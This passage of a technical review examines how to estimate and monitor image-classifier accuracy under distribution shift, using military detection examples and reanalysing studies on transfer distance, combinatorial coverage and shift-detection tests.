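In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study how to check an existing model. They assume the user knows the source domain and the target inputs perfectly, as if both samples were infinite. Even then, a method that must work for any classifier can determine target accuracy only if the user's assumptions leave exactly one possibility for P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. If two possibilities remained, one could build a classifier that, wherever they differ, picks an answer that is less likely under the first than under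 the second. Its error would be higher under the first, and the user could not tell from the data which possibility is true. The theorem does not rule out determining the accuracy of some particular classifiers, because a classifier's error might happen to be the same under both possibilities.

The same paper shows that even the choice between covariate shift and label shift can be undecidable. For example, suppose a simplified detector distinguishes only two kinds of photograph, those it flags and those it does not. In a source test on 500 targets and 500 other objects, it flags 400 targets and 25 others, so its accuracy is 87.5%. In a new area, it flags 1,250 of 10,000 objects. The table gives two explanations that fit these results equally well.

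| | If only the class frequencies changed | If only the mix of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets among the 1,250 flagged | 800 | about 1,176 |
| Precision | 64% | 94% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 84% |

Accuracy has risen by 6 points under one explanation and fallen by more than 3 under the other. Garg and colleagues claim that the two explanations give different error rates for every classifier, which is too strong. For a detector that is right on 95% of targets and 95% of other objects, tested on equal numbers of each, both explanations give an accuracy of 95%. Their conclusion still holds, because it only requires the error rates to differ in some cases.

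### What each assumption restores

An assumption restores a label-free check by ruling out the rival explanations. Several practical estimators rely on such assumptions, sometimes without stating them.

| Assumption | What the user can then work out | What would break it in war |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with every kind of target input also present in the source data | Target accuracy, by re-weighting the source test results | Camouflage or equipment that the source data never contained; decoys |
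| Label shift, with each class looking the same as before | How common each class is, and from that accuracy and precision | Repainted vehicles; a different background of civilian objects |
| Concept shift on at most a known share c of target inputs, with the overlap in the first row | A range of c either side of the covariate-shift estimate | More decoys, or a change of allegiance, after someone has set c |
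| A small distance and a small λ | An upper limit on target error | A change in what an object signifies |

Under covariate shift, the user weights each source test result by how much more common its kind of input is in the target domain:

ε_T(f) = E_S[(p_T(x) / p_S(x)) × L(y, f(x))]

where E_S is the average over source examples and L marks mistakes as before. For the invented vehicle model that was right on 98% of clear photographs and 70% of hazy ones, a move from 10% haze to 80% haze gives each hazy photograph a weight of 8 and each clear one a weight of 0.22. The result is the 76% found earlier, without a label from the coast. If the source data contained no haze, the formula would divide by zero. If it contained ten hazy photographs in a thousand, those ten would determine most of the estimate, with a margin of more than 20 points either way.

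This assumption is reasonable for weather, lighting and terrain that the source data include in some quantity, but weak for anything an opponent can alter. A new kind of netting over a vehicle removes the overlap between the source data and the new domain, and a convincing decoy changes the correct label for an image like those in the source data.

Weighting can also increase the target error. Ben-David and colleagues showed this in 2010 with two examples that have the same unlabelled points but different target labels. In both, the source points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their class is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The only models available predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off on the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the source points above 0.9, and all the target points lie in that range. Weighting cuts the target error from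 100% to almost zero if the target points are in class 1, as in the source, but raises it from zero to almost 100% if they are in class 0.

Under label shift, the weights are p_T(y) / p_S(y), one for each class. The user can infer from the unlabelled inputs how common each class is in the target domain, provided that no class looks like a mixture of the others. Label shift is most plausible when the camera, season and place stay the same and only the number of targets changes, for example when an army mobilises in an area that a drone has watched for months. A move from desert to jungle changes how every class looks against its background, so the assumption fails even without an opponent.

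Assuming that concept shift is limited, rather than absent, accounts better for decoys. If the covariate-shift estimate of accuracy is 93% and the right answer has changed on at most 5% of target inputs, accuracy lies between 88% and 98%. The images cannot establish the 5% limit, so it has to come from labels or from other evidence, such as agents' reports or inspections on the ground. The limit can also go out of date.

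How pessimistic to be depends on who controls the change. Mishra and Liu justify one of their assumptions by observing that, in practice, nobody sets the correct labels so as to defeat the model. That is true for satellite images of crops, and for hills and snow in a war zone, but not for vehicles whose owners want the detector to fail. Decoys cost money and an opponent may not know how the detector works, so the worst case in the theorems is not the likely one, but a user cannot dismiss it.

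### Models that tie on source data

The error bound is also the same for any two models from H with the same source error, however differently they perform in the target domain. This is because its distance and λ depend on the two domains and on the set H, not on the particular model.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies how far such models diverge. It calls a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. In a simple epidemic model, for example, early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early cases equally well,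 but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

They found a similar pattern in real data from UK Biobank, a large British medical database. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each group. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on subjects whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation is weak partly because the models nearly tied on the first test, so the wide spread on the second is stronger evidence.

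D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. All scored 75.9% on the usual test, give or take 0.11 points. In every application they examined, including computer vision, tests under changed conditions gave evidence of underspecification, meaning that models with equivalent scores on the usual test can behave differently in other conditions. The seed can thus affect how a model performs in a new theatre with little effect on its source score. If a supplier retrains a detector and reports the same score as before, the buyer still needs to repeat the target-domain tests.

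Disagreement between retrained copies does reveal errors without labels or assumptions about the shift. If two copies disagree on 20% of the target photographs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those photographs, so at least one copy has an error rate of 10% or more. Agreement doesn't show that the copies are accurate, because both can make the same mistakes.

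## Comparing the new domain with the training data

Before deployment, a user can compare target data with training data to judge whether the target domain lies inside a model's operating envelope. One method summarizes the comparison as a single number, the transfer distance. Another lists the combinations of conditions in each dataset and calculates the set-difference coverage, the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the training data. Researchers from three American universities tried both methods on the aircraft detector transferred from Southern to Northern California. Their published accounts of the same images differ enough that readers can use them to test the methods as well as to see how they work.

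### Measuring a transfer distance

*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) defines a transfer distance as any function that takes the source and target distributions and returns a number. Most of the work is getting usable distributions out of images. Comparing pixels directly gives results that are hard to interpret, so the researchers use a five-step process instead.

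1. **Encode the images.** An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. The researchers start with the weights of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and train them further on the southern images.
2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the encoded southern images vary most. The researchers keep the first two, so each image becomes a point on a flat map.
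3. **Fit a density.** They describe the points with a Gaussian mixture, p(x) = Σ π_k N(x | μ_k, σ_k), which is a sum of bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster k has a weight π_k, a centre μ_k and a spread σ_k.
4. **Measure the distance** between the source density and the target density.
5. **Set a threshold.** They split the source data into parts and measure the distances between the parts. A target that lies much farther away than the parts lie from each other is outside the envelope. Cody and colleagues, who described this step in their 2020 presentation, suggest revising the threshold later with data from successful missions.

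For the fourth step the researchers use one of two standard measures:

KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

H(P, Q) = √(Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²) / √2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Hellinger distance are both zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose 90% of source photographs are clear and 10% are hazy, while on a new coast 20% are clear and 80% are hazy. The KL divergence is 1.15 from source to target and 1.36 from target to source, and the Hellinger distance is 0.54 in both directions. The Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, but the KL divergence has no upper limit. Neither is an error rate, so a user can't add either one to the source error the way the error bound adds its own distance term, and can only compare it with a threshold.

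The threshold's meaning depends on how testers split the source data. If they split it at random, every part contains the same airports and weather, so the distances between parts reflect only chance differences in which images each part received. A target can lie well beyond such a threshold and still be easy for the model. Parts that each held one airport or one season would be a better basis for the threshold, because testers could train a model on some parts and check how well it worked on the others.

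The distance between two datasets can also hide a change in a rare class. Cody, Adams and Beling studied a hydraulic actuator, a machine part that moves a load by fluid pressure, before and after engineers took it apart and rebuilt it. A classifier had told healthy from damaged states with 98% accuracy, but did little better than chance after the rebuild. The Hellinger distance between the old and new sensor data was 0.22 for the healthy state and 0.54 for the damaged state. When 60% of the data came from a damaged actuator, the overall distance was 0.41, but with 1% it was 0.22, the same as for healthy data alone. A machine in service yields mostly healthy data, so the overall distance would not reveal the change that made the classifier fail. The same problem arises with unlabelled images of a region with few military vehicles, because their distance from the training images depends almost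 entirely on the background.

### Counting combinations of conditions

The second method comes from software testing. Programs often fail only when certain settings occur together, so testers measure how many combinations of settings their tests include. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe 7,489 tests for a spacecraft program with 82 variables. Although nobody had designed the tests to cover combinations, they included every possible combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables.

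*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to compare data sets. Lanus and Freeman later illustrated it with four animals.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Every value of every feature occurs at least once in the table, so checking the values one at a time shows no gap. The three features form three pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 12. The table contains 10 of these, a coverage of 83%. The two missing combinations are a hairy animal that lays eggs, such as a platypus, and an egg-laying animal that lives in the ocean, such as a sea turtle.

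A t-way combination is a choice of values for t features at once, so the pairs above are 2-way combinations. If T_t is the set of t-way combinations in the target data and S_t the set in the source data, then

set-difference coverage = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

where T_t \ S_t contains the combinations that occur in the target and not in the source. A value of 0 means that the source contains every combination in the target, and 1 means that it contains none, so despite the name a high value is bad. Suppose the four animals are the source, and the target consists of a wolf and a sea turtle. The target has six pairs of values, and only the egg-laying ocean animal is new, so the result is 1/6. In the other direction, five of the source's ten pairs are absent from the target, which gives 1/2. A model may therefore transfer well one way and badly the other.

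The tester must first divide continuous quantities such as brightness into bins, and chooses how many to use. The tester also chooses t, the number of variables in each combination. As t rises, the combinations become more specific and more of those in the new domain are absent from the training data, so a pass mark set for pairs does not apply to triples.

Cody and colleagues propose comparing a mission profile with the training data of several models and choosing the model whose data fit the profile best. Unlike transfer distance, this method requires no images of the target. An air force planning its first flight over a region may already know the season, terrain and viewing angle that make up the profile.

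### The California aircraft detector

The images come from a public collection of 32,000 colour satellite pictures, each 20 pixels square, of which 8,000 show an aircraft. The detector decides whether an image contains an aircraft. Cody and colleagues counted about 22,000 southern images and 10,000 northern ones. In *ATTL*, a 2021 paper on choosing images for retraining, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues give 21,151 and 10,849.

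The collection records little about each picture except its location, so the researchers derived conditions from the pixels. They calculated the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness, and divided the range of each of these twelve quantities into three equal bins. Pairing every bin with the label "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
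|---|---|---|
| Combinations present | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Present here and absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The northern set is half the size of the southern set but more varied. A detector trained in the South was right on 98% of southern images and 93% of northern ones. A detector trained in the North showed no such drop on southern images. The coverage figures are consistent with both results, but two transfers between the same two regions are weak evidence, because a random guess would have a 50% chance of picking the worse direction.

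The eight new combinations all involve aircraft. Four pair aircraft with low red, green, blue or brightness in the image, and the other four pair aircraft with strong variation in red, blue, hue or brightness. A dark image of an aircraft can count four times, because it is usually dark in every colour. If the researchers had listed only brightness, it would have counted once. The 12% therefore depends partly on how many overlapping quantities they listed.

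The new pairs also occur in too few images to explain most of the lost accuracy. Ahamed and colleagues report that fewer than 100 northern images, or less than 1%, contain any of them. Their detector was 92.19% accurate in the North, which means it made about 850 errors. At 98% accuracy, it would have made about 220. Even if it was wrong about every image with a new pair, those images would account for at most about a sixth of the extra errors. The new pairs may still be a sign that the northern images are more varied in general.

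The calculation also needed labels. Each combination includes "plane" or "no plane", so someone had to label the northern images first, and the user could then have measured the detector's accuracy directly. Without the labels, the twelve quantities taken one at a time would have shown no difference between the regions, because pictures without aircraft fill all 36 bins in both. Ahamed and colleagues define a version without labels that could find differences in combinations of several quantities, but they report no results for it.

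The transfer distances are harder to interpret. In 2020 Cody and colleagues described the distances between parts of the southern data with a normal distribution of mean −11.8 and spread 3.77, and the distances from the southern data to the Northern California data with one of mean −12.1 and spread 4.39. They called these KL divergences, but a KL divergence between two distributions cannot be negative, so the figures must be something else, perhaps sums over densities that the researchers had not scaled to add up to one. Because −12.1 is less than −11.8, the figures would place the northern data closer to the southern data than parts of the southern data are to each other. The researchers evidently treated the more negative number as the greater distance. Either way, the two distributions overlap by more than 90%, so a single measurement could hardly show which of them it came from.

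Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) report a mean KL divergence of 5.60 between southern samples and 5.97 between southern and northern samples, a difference of about 7%, but do not report the spread. They write that this small difference corresponds to a "slight drop" in accuracy. But accuracy in their experiment fell from nearly 98% to nearly 85%, which they elsewhere call large enough to count as failure in defence use. A user who saw only the two divergence values would have had no reason to expect so large a fall.

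Sorting the northern images by whether the detector was right showed a clearer pattern. Aircraft that it recognised lay at a distance of 0.94 from southern aircraft, and aircraft that it missed lay at 1.99. Images without aircraft lay at 2.34 from their southern counterparts when the detector was right and 3.11 when it raised a false alarm. Within each class, the images it got wrong were farther away, so the measure is related to the detector's errors. However, no single threshold would separate correct results from errors, because correctly classified images without aircraft were farther away than missed aircraft. The sorting again requires labels.

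In the three accounts, detectors with about the same accuracy in the South scored 93%, 92% and 85% in the North. The researchers do not explain the spread, which could come from differences in training or in how they divided the images. A transfer distance calculated from the images alone and the set-difference coverage would both be the same for all detectors trained and tested on the same data. These measures describe the change between domains but do not show how well a particular model will perform in the new one.

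### Choosing target images for retraining

Developers can also use a list of new combinations to choose target images for retraining. Cody and colleagues selected the northern images that contained 5-way combinations absent from the South, added them to the southern training set and trained a new detector. They tested it on the remaining northern images. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of images chosen at random.

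| Training data | Accuracy on northern test images |
|---|---|
| Southern images only | 93% |
| Plus 146 chosen images | 96% |
| Plus 146 random images | 95% |
| Plus 157 chosen images | 97% |
| Plus 157 random images | 95% |
| Southern detector fine-tuned on 80% of northern images | 98% |

The 146 images came from combinations that all included the label, and the 157 from combinations with or without it. Random northern images raised accuracy by 2 points in both comparisons. Chosen images raised it by 3 points with 146 images and by 4 points with 157. The last row is based on about 8,000 labelled northern images, so it shows what is possible with plentiful target data, which are seldom available at the start of a military operation.

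The comparison between chosen and random images is flawed because the researchers had to remove the chosen images from the test set after training on them. If those images were unusually hard, the remaining test was easier than the one used for the randomly retrained detector. The chosen images made up about 1.5% of the northern set. If the randomly retrained detector was wrong about all of them, removing them would by itself raise its score by about 1.5 points. That could account for the whole 1-point advantage with 146 images and up to three-quarters of the 2-point advantage with 157.

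Ahamed and colleagues repeated the comparison with five set sizes and trained three detectors for each set. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the error rate that the detector retrained on random images would need on the chosen images for the easier test to explain the entire gap.

| Images added | Accuracy, chosen | Accuracy, random | Gap in points | Error rate on chosen images that would explain the gap |
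|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% | 0.10 | 13% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% | 0.73 | 38% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% | 1.57 | 47% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% | 1.13 | 20% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% | 0.93 | 14% |

The original detector was wrong about 8% of northern images. Error rates of 13% to 20% are quite plausible on images selected for being unusual, so the easier test could explain the gaps in three of the five rows. Rates of 38% and 47% are less likely, and in those two rows the chosen images probably did help the detector learn. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the detectors on the same test set. They also cite the gap as evidence that the chosen images are hard, but the harder those images are, the weaker the gap is as evidence of better training. They propose training on only some of the images with new combinations and keeping the rest in a common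 test set, which is a sound remedy.

The newer results also cast doubt on the older ones. With 150 chosen images, the detector reached 94.2%, while the 2020 presentation had reported 96% to 97% with about the same number. The detector needed 395 to 879 images to match those scores. The number of images selected also differs, and neither account explains why. 5-way combinations that included the label yielded 146 images in 2020 and 879 in 2021.

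Random selection is therefore a strong alternative. It needs no list of conditions, and developers label only the images they draw, whereas the method in these experiments needs labels for the whole northern set before it can select any images. Fine-tuning did not clearly beat random selection either. Ahamed and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on about 2,090 northern images that had no close match in the South, and its accuracy ranged from 95.4% to 96.2%. Adding 879 random images to the southern training set had given 96.15%.

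### Tests on rotated digits and other data

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into on an autoencoder's map. An image counted as uncovered if any 2-way combination of its factor values, such as a particular digit with a particular darkness, never appeared in the upright digits.

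| Rotation | Accuracy overall | On covered images | On uncovered images | Target combinations absent from source | Source combinations absent from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

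At every angle, the classifier did much worse on uncovered images than on covered ones. The comparison is fair because all the images at a given angle share the same rotation, and it is the best evidence that coverage identifies difficult inputs. A user could send uncovered images to a human analyst first. But accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96% to 21%, so the classifier can be unreliable on those too.

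Set-difference coverage did not predict overall accuracy. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the classifier was nearly always right, and at 75 degrees, where it was usually wrong. The reverse measure, the share of source combinations absent from the target, rose steadily as accuracy fell. In California, however, the reverse measure was higher for the move that did not lower accuracy (12%) than for the move that did (2%). Nobody has given a rule for deciding in advance which of the two measures to trust.

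The results on the digits also give less support for retraining on chosen images. Fine-tuning the classifier only on uncovered images did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Images drawn from the same regions of the map as the uncovered ones did help. The researchers suggest that isolated odd cases distort the boundaries between classes, while a wider sample from the same regions preserves those boundaries.

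Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tried to make coverage more reliable across different kinds of data. They used metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of the same class lie close together and examples of different classes lie far apart. They applied three such methods to six public data sets, on subjects ranging from wine to breast cancer, and binned the transformed features. For each data set, they used the reverse measure to compare the combinations in correctly and incorrectly classified test examples, and counted a larger difference as better. The best of the three methods beat the original features in 10 of 18 cases (six data sets with 2-way, 3-way and 4-way combinations), tied in five and lost in three, all on a data set about rice.

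These results are probably too favourable. Cody and Freeman picked the best method for each case after seeing the results. They also learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test examples, which a user in a new domain would not have. A more basic problem is that the two groups differ in size. In the cancer data, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 105 of 114 test examples right and 9 wrong. Nine examples contain fewer combinations than 105 do, so more of the training combinations will be absent from them even if the errors are random. This would make the difference larger for more accurate classifiers, as Cody and Freeman observed. The one pairing of classifier and data set with almost no difference had 48% accuracy, which makes the two groups nearly equal in size.

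### Deciding which conditions to list

Every coverage figure depends on the list of conditions, so a tester needs to know which of them affect the model. In the exclusion experiments on satellite images of aircraft, researchers test this by withholding one combination at a time from training. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report the p-values for the findings in a presentation also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the condition made no difference.

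| Condition | p-value for precision | p-value for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Type of landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Maximum sideways viewing angle | 0.641 | 0.239 |

The usual cut-off is 0.05, but running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one result will fall below that by chance. Under a stricter cut-off of 0.005, which allows for this, only landscape and hour of day remain significant. The evidence that season matters is weak, and the lack of an effect from viewing angle may reflect the range of angles in this collection. A p-value also does not measure how much accuracy a model loses. The experiments are still more informative than a coverage figure alone, because they deliberately change the training data and hold the rest of the training process constant.

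Coverage also ignores how often a combination occurs, so one image of an aircraft on snow counts the same as a thousand. This makes sense for conventional software, where the same inputs reproduce the same fault. But a learning algorithm rarely learns much from a single example, so researchers have begun to weight combinations by frequency. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study with several older types of machine-learning algorithm, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that an uneven mix of combinations could either raise or lower performance. Adding data did not always remove this effect. Standard measures of which features matter most to a model did not predict the effect, so a tester cannot yet use frequencies to estimate a model's accuracy.

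Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe how an armed force might use the method despite these limits. In their example, a unit has a model trained in the desert and is planning a mission in the Arctic. If the desert data include enough of the Arctic combinations, the unit uses the model. If another model's data fit better, it uses that one. If particular gaps remain, people watch the model closely in those conditions while developers collect or synthesise data to fill them. This is a reasonable way to direct limited attention, but using the desert model because its data cover enough combinations is risky, since "enough" has no established value and the digit classifier performed poorly despite good coverage.

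The greatest limit is the list of conditions, because the comparison cannot detect a condition that nobody listed. In the digit study, the relation between coverage and error vanished when the researchers left out the region on the autoencoder's map. The region was the only factor that reflected rotation, so without it a digit turned on its side had much the same description as an upright one. The California list consisted of colours and brightness, so it could not register a new type of aircraft unless the aircraft changed the colours of the picture. Incomplete lists are also a problem for regulators. Stefani (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to show that they have verified a machine-learning component under all relevant operating conditions. An applicant can show this for a declared list, but even a perfect score does not establish that the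 list includes every relevant condition.

Comparing the images can reveal some of what the list omits. DataEval, a software library for inspecting data sets, marks an image as uncovered if the set contains too few similar images. Its *Coverage* documentation gives the example of a collection with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches, a gap that a check of the recorded conditions would probably miss. The same calculation could flag target images that have few similar images in the source data. The result depends on how the software measures similarity, and an encoder that discards small details may treat a decoy as similar to a real aircraft. Someone also has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common before that condition can go on the list.

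## Detecting a shift in live data

Comparing the training data with the new domain before deployment misses later changes, such as snowfall, spray drying on a lens or an opponent repainting its vehicles. Software can check unlabelled incoming images for such changes. The simplest checks detect only that the images have changed. Finding out whether the model has become less accurate takes more work and usually some labels.

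### Batch tests

A two-sample test compares a batch of target images with a batch of source images and reports a shift if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%. One widely used test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), begins with a measure of similarity between two images x and x′:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The similarity is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate that depends on the constant σ. The test then calculates

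MMD² = A_SS + A_TT − 2 A_ST

where A_SS is the average similarity between two source images, A_TT the average between two target images, and A_ST the average between a source image and a target image. If both batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.6 within each batch and 0.5 across them, the result is 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the software pools all the images, divides them at random into two new batches and recalculates, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give 0.2 or more, the test reports a shift.

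Such tests work poorly on raw pixels because an image contains so many of them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of compressing the images first. It applied ten kinds of artificial shift, such as noise, rotation and the removal of one class, to handwritten digits and small photographs. It then ran either MMD on all the compressed numbers together or a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each. The KS test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of source images and 45% of target images fall below some brightness, for example, the gap is at least 0.15. Because the paper ran K of these tests at once, it lowered the cut-off for each from 0.05 to 0.05/K. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift.

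| Method | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was also one of the easiest to run, since it needs only the class probabilities that the model already produces. But its detection rate varied widely between shifts. With 20 images, it always detected a batch that contained only the digit zero, sometimes rotated or moved. It detected slight noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. When the shift affected a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A new type of vehicle that appears in a few images of a large area would therefore be hard to detect this way.

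In principle, MMD can detect changes in how features combine that separate KS tests miss, such as vehicles moving from roads into woods while the amounts of vehicles, road and woodland stay the same. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, explains that with a suitable similarity measure MMD responds to any difference in the joint distribution of the features. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, however, the separate tests did about as well as MMD.

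In a newer comparison, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three classifiers on one collection of real aerial images and tested them on two others with matching classes. On the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98% to 84% for the smallest classifier and from 99% to 91% for the best. They then ran batch tests from two open-source libraries on 16, 32 or 64 images at a time. Detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest, had high detection rates even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in small batches. These rates count only batches from the new collections, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

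Neither study deals with the correlation between neighbouring video frames, which Rabanser and colleagues leave as an open problem. At 30 frames a second, 64 consecutive frames span about two seconds and show nearly the same stretch of ground. They may differ clearly from the training data as a whole even if the drone is flying over the region where the developers collected that data. Sampling one frame a minute would reduce the correlation, but collecting 64 frames would then take over an hour.

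### Single-image tests

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each image is, so software can pass a strange image to an analyst at once. The simplest score is the model's confidence, which depends only on the differences between the raw class scores. Suppose a detector gives one image raw scores of 10 for "aircraft" and 6 for "no aircraft", and gives another 3 and −1. Its confidence is 98% for both, although the second image matches the known classes much more weakly. The energy score reflects how strong the match is by taking the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, usually with a minus sign. Without the minus sign, it is about 10 for the first image and 3 for the second. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much those features normally vary.

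Researchers usually report two measures of how well a score works. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers instead define FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar images that the software wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

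Almansour and Tonguz tested six such scores on the aerial images and found AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 and FPR95 values of 83% to 88%. These results are poor. Depending on the definition of FPR95, either most familiar images cause false alarms or most unfamiliar ones go undetected. The Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC but took 3.7 milliseconds per image, 15 times as long as plain confidence.

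A shift that is hard to detect in one image can be easy to detect in a batch. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.72 means that the two averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The average score of 16 independent images has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same gap becomes 3.3 standard errors.

Results also depend on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. In benchmarks, a "near" set resembles the training images but contains other classes, and a "far" set looks altogether different. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a method tested with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar set. The method's FPR95 was 60% on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 but 0.01% on handwritten digits. A score that responds to colour and texture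 may be enough to pick out a digit, but separating two kinds of truck requires finer detail.

Far sets are sometimes harder than near ones, though. In *AOE* (2026), plain confidence had an FPR95 of 48% on near sets and 32% on far ones when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, but 55% and 59% when they came from CIFAR-100. Methods can also rank differently on near and far sets. In *RankOOD* (2025), the G-ODIN method came first on far sets for CIFAR-100 but last on near sets for every collection tested. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports large gains on far sets but a consistent loss on one near set. Near results are probably the better guide for military use, because a new theatre seen from above still has roads, fields and vehicles.

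These benchmarks also favour the detectors more than most changes of theatre would, because their unfamiliar images belong to classes that the model does not know. All the model's answers on those images are wrong, so withholding them is right. In the aerial study the classes stayed the same, and the smallest classifier still classified about 84% of the new images correctly, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have withheld about five correct answers for every wrong one.

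### Harmless shifts

A batch test becomes more sensitive as it receives more data, until it detects differences too small to matter. Suppose the average brightness of the images rises by 0.05 standard deviations. With n images on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, so

z = 0.05 / √(2/n)

With 100 images in each set, z is about 0.35 and the change is undetectable. With 10,000, z is about 3.5, which would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons. The brightness has changed by the same small amount in both cases, and the model may be just as accurate as before.

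Rabanser and colleagues found two real examples of harmless shift. In the first, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a turntable's rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their shift tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The shift tests also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

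To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the same researchers propose labelling only the images that a source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and testing the model on those. They report that this approximated target accuracy well with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. That is unlikely to hold in general, because the most unusual images are often the hardest. A low score on them is a reason to investigate, but a random sample would give a fairer estimate of overall accuracy.

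### Monitoring the error rate

If true answers arrive during use, even late, the software can test the model's error rate directly. For example, a patrol may later confirm what the detector marked. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed such a test. It calculates an upper limit on the source error rate, U, from held-out source data. As labelled target examples arrive, it keeps updating a lower limit on the target error rate, L_t, and raises an alarm when

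L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. If the source error is at most 5% and the user tolerates 5 points more, the alarm sounds once the evidence shows a target error above 10%. A shift that leaves the error rate within that tolerance should not set it off, however visible it is in the images.

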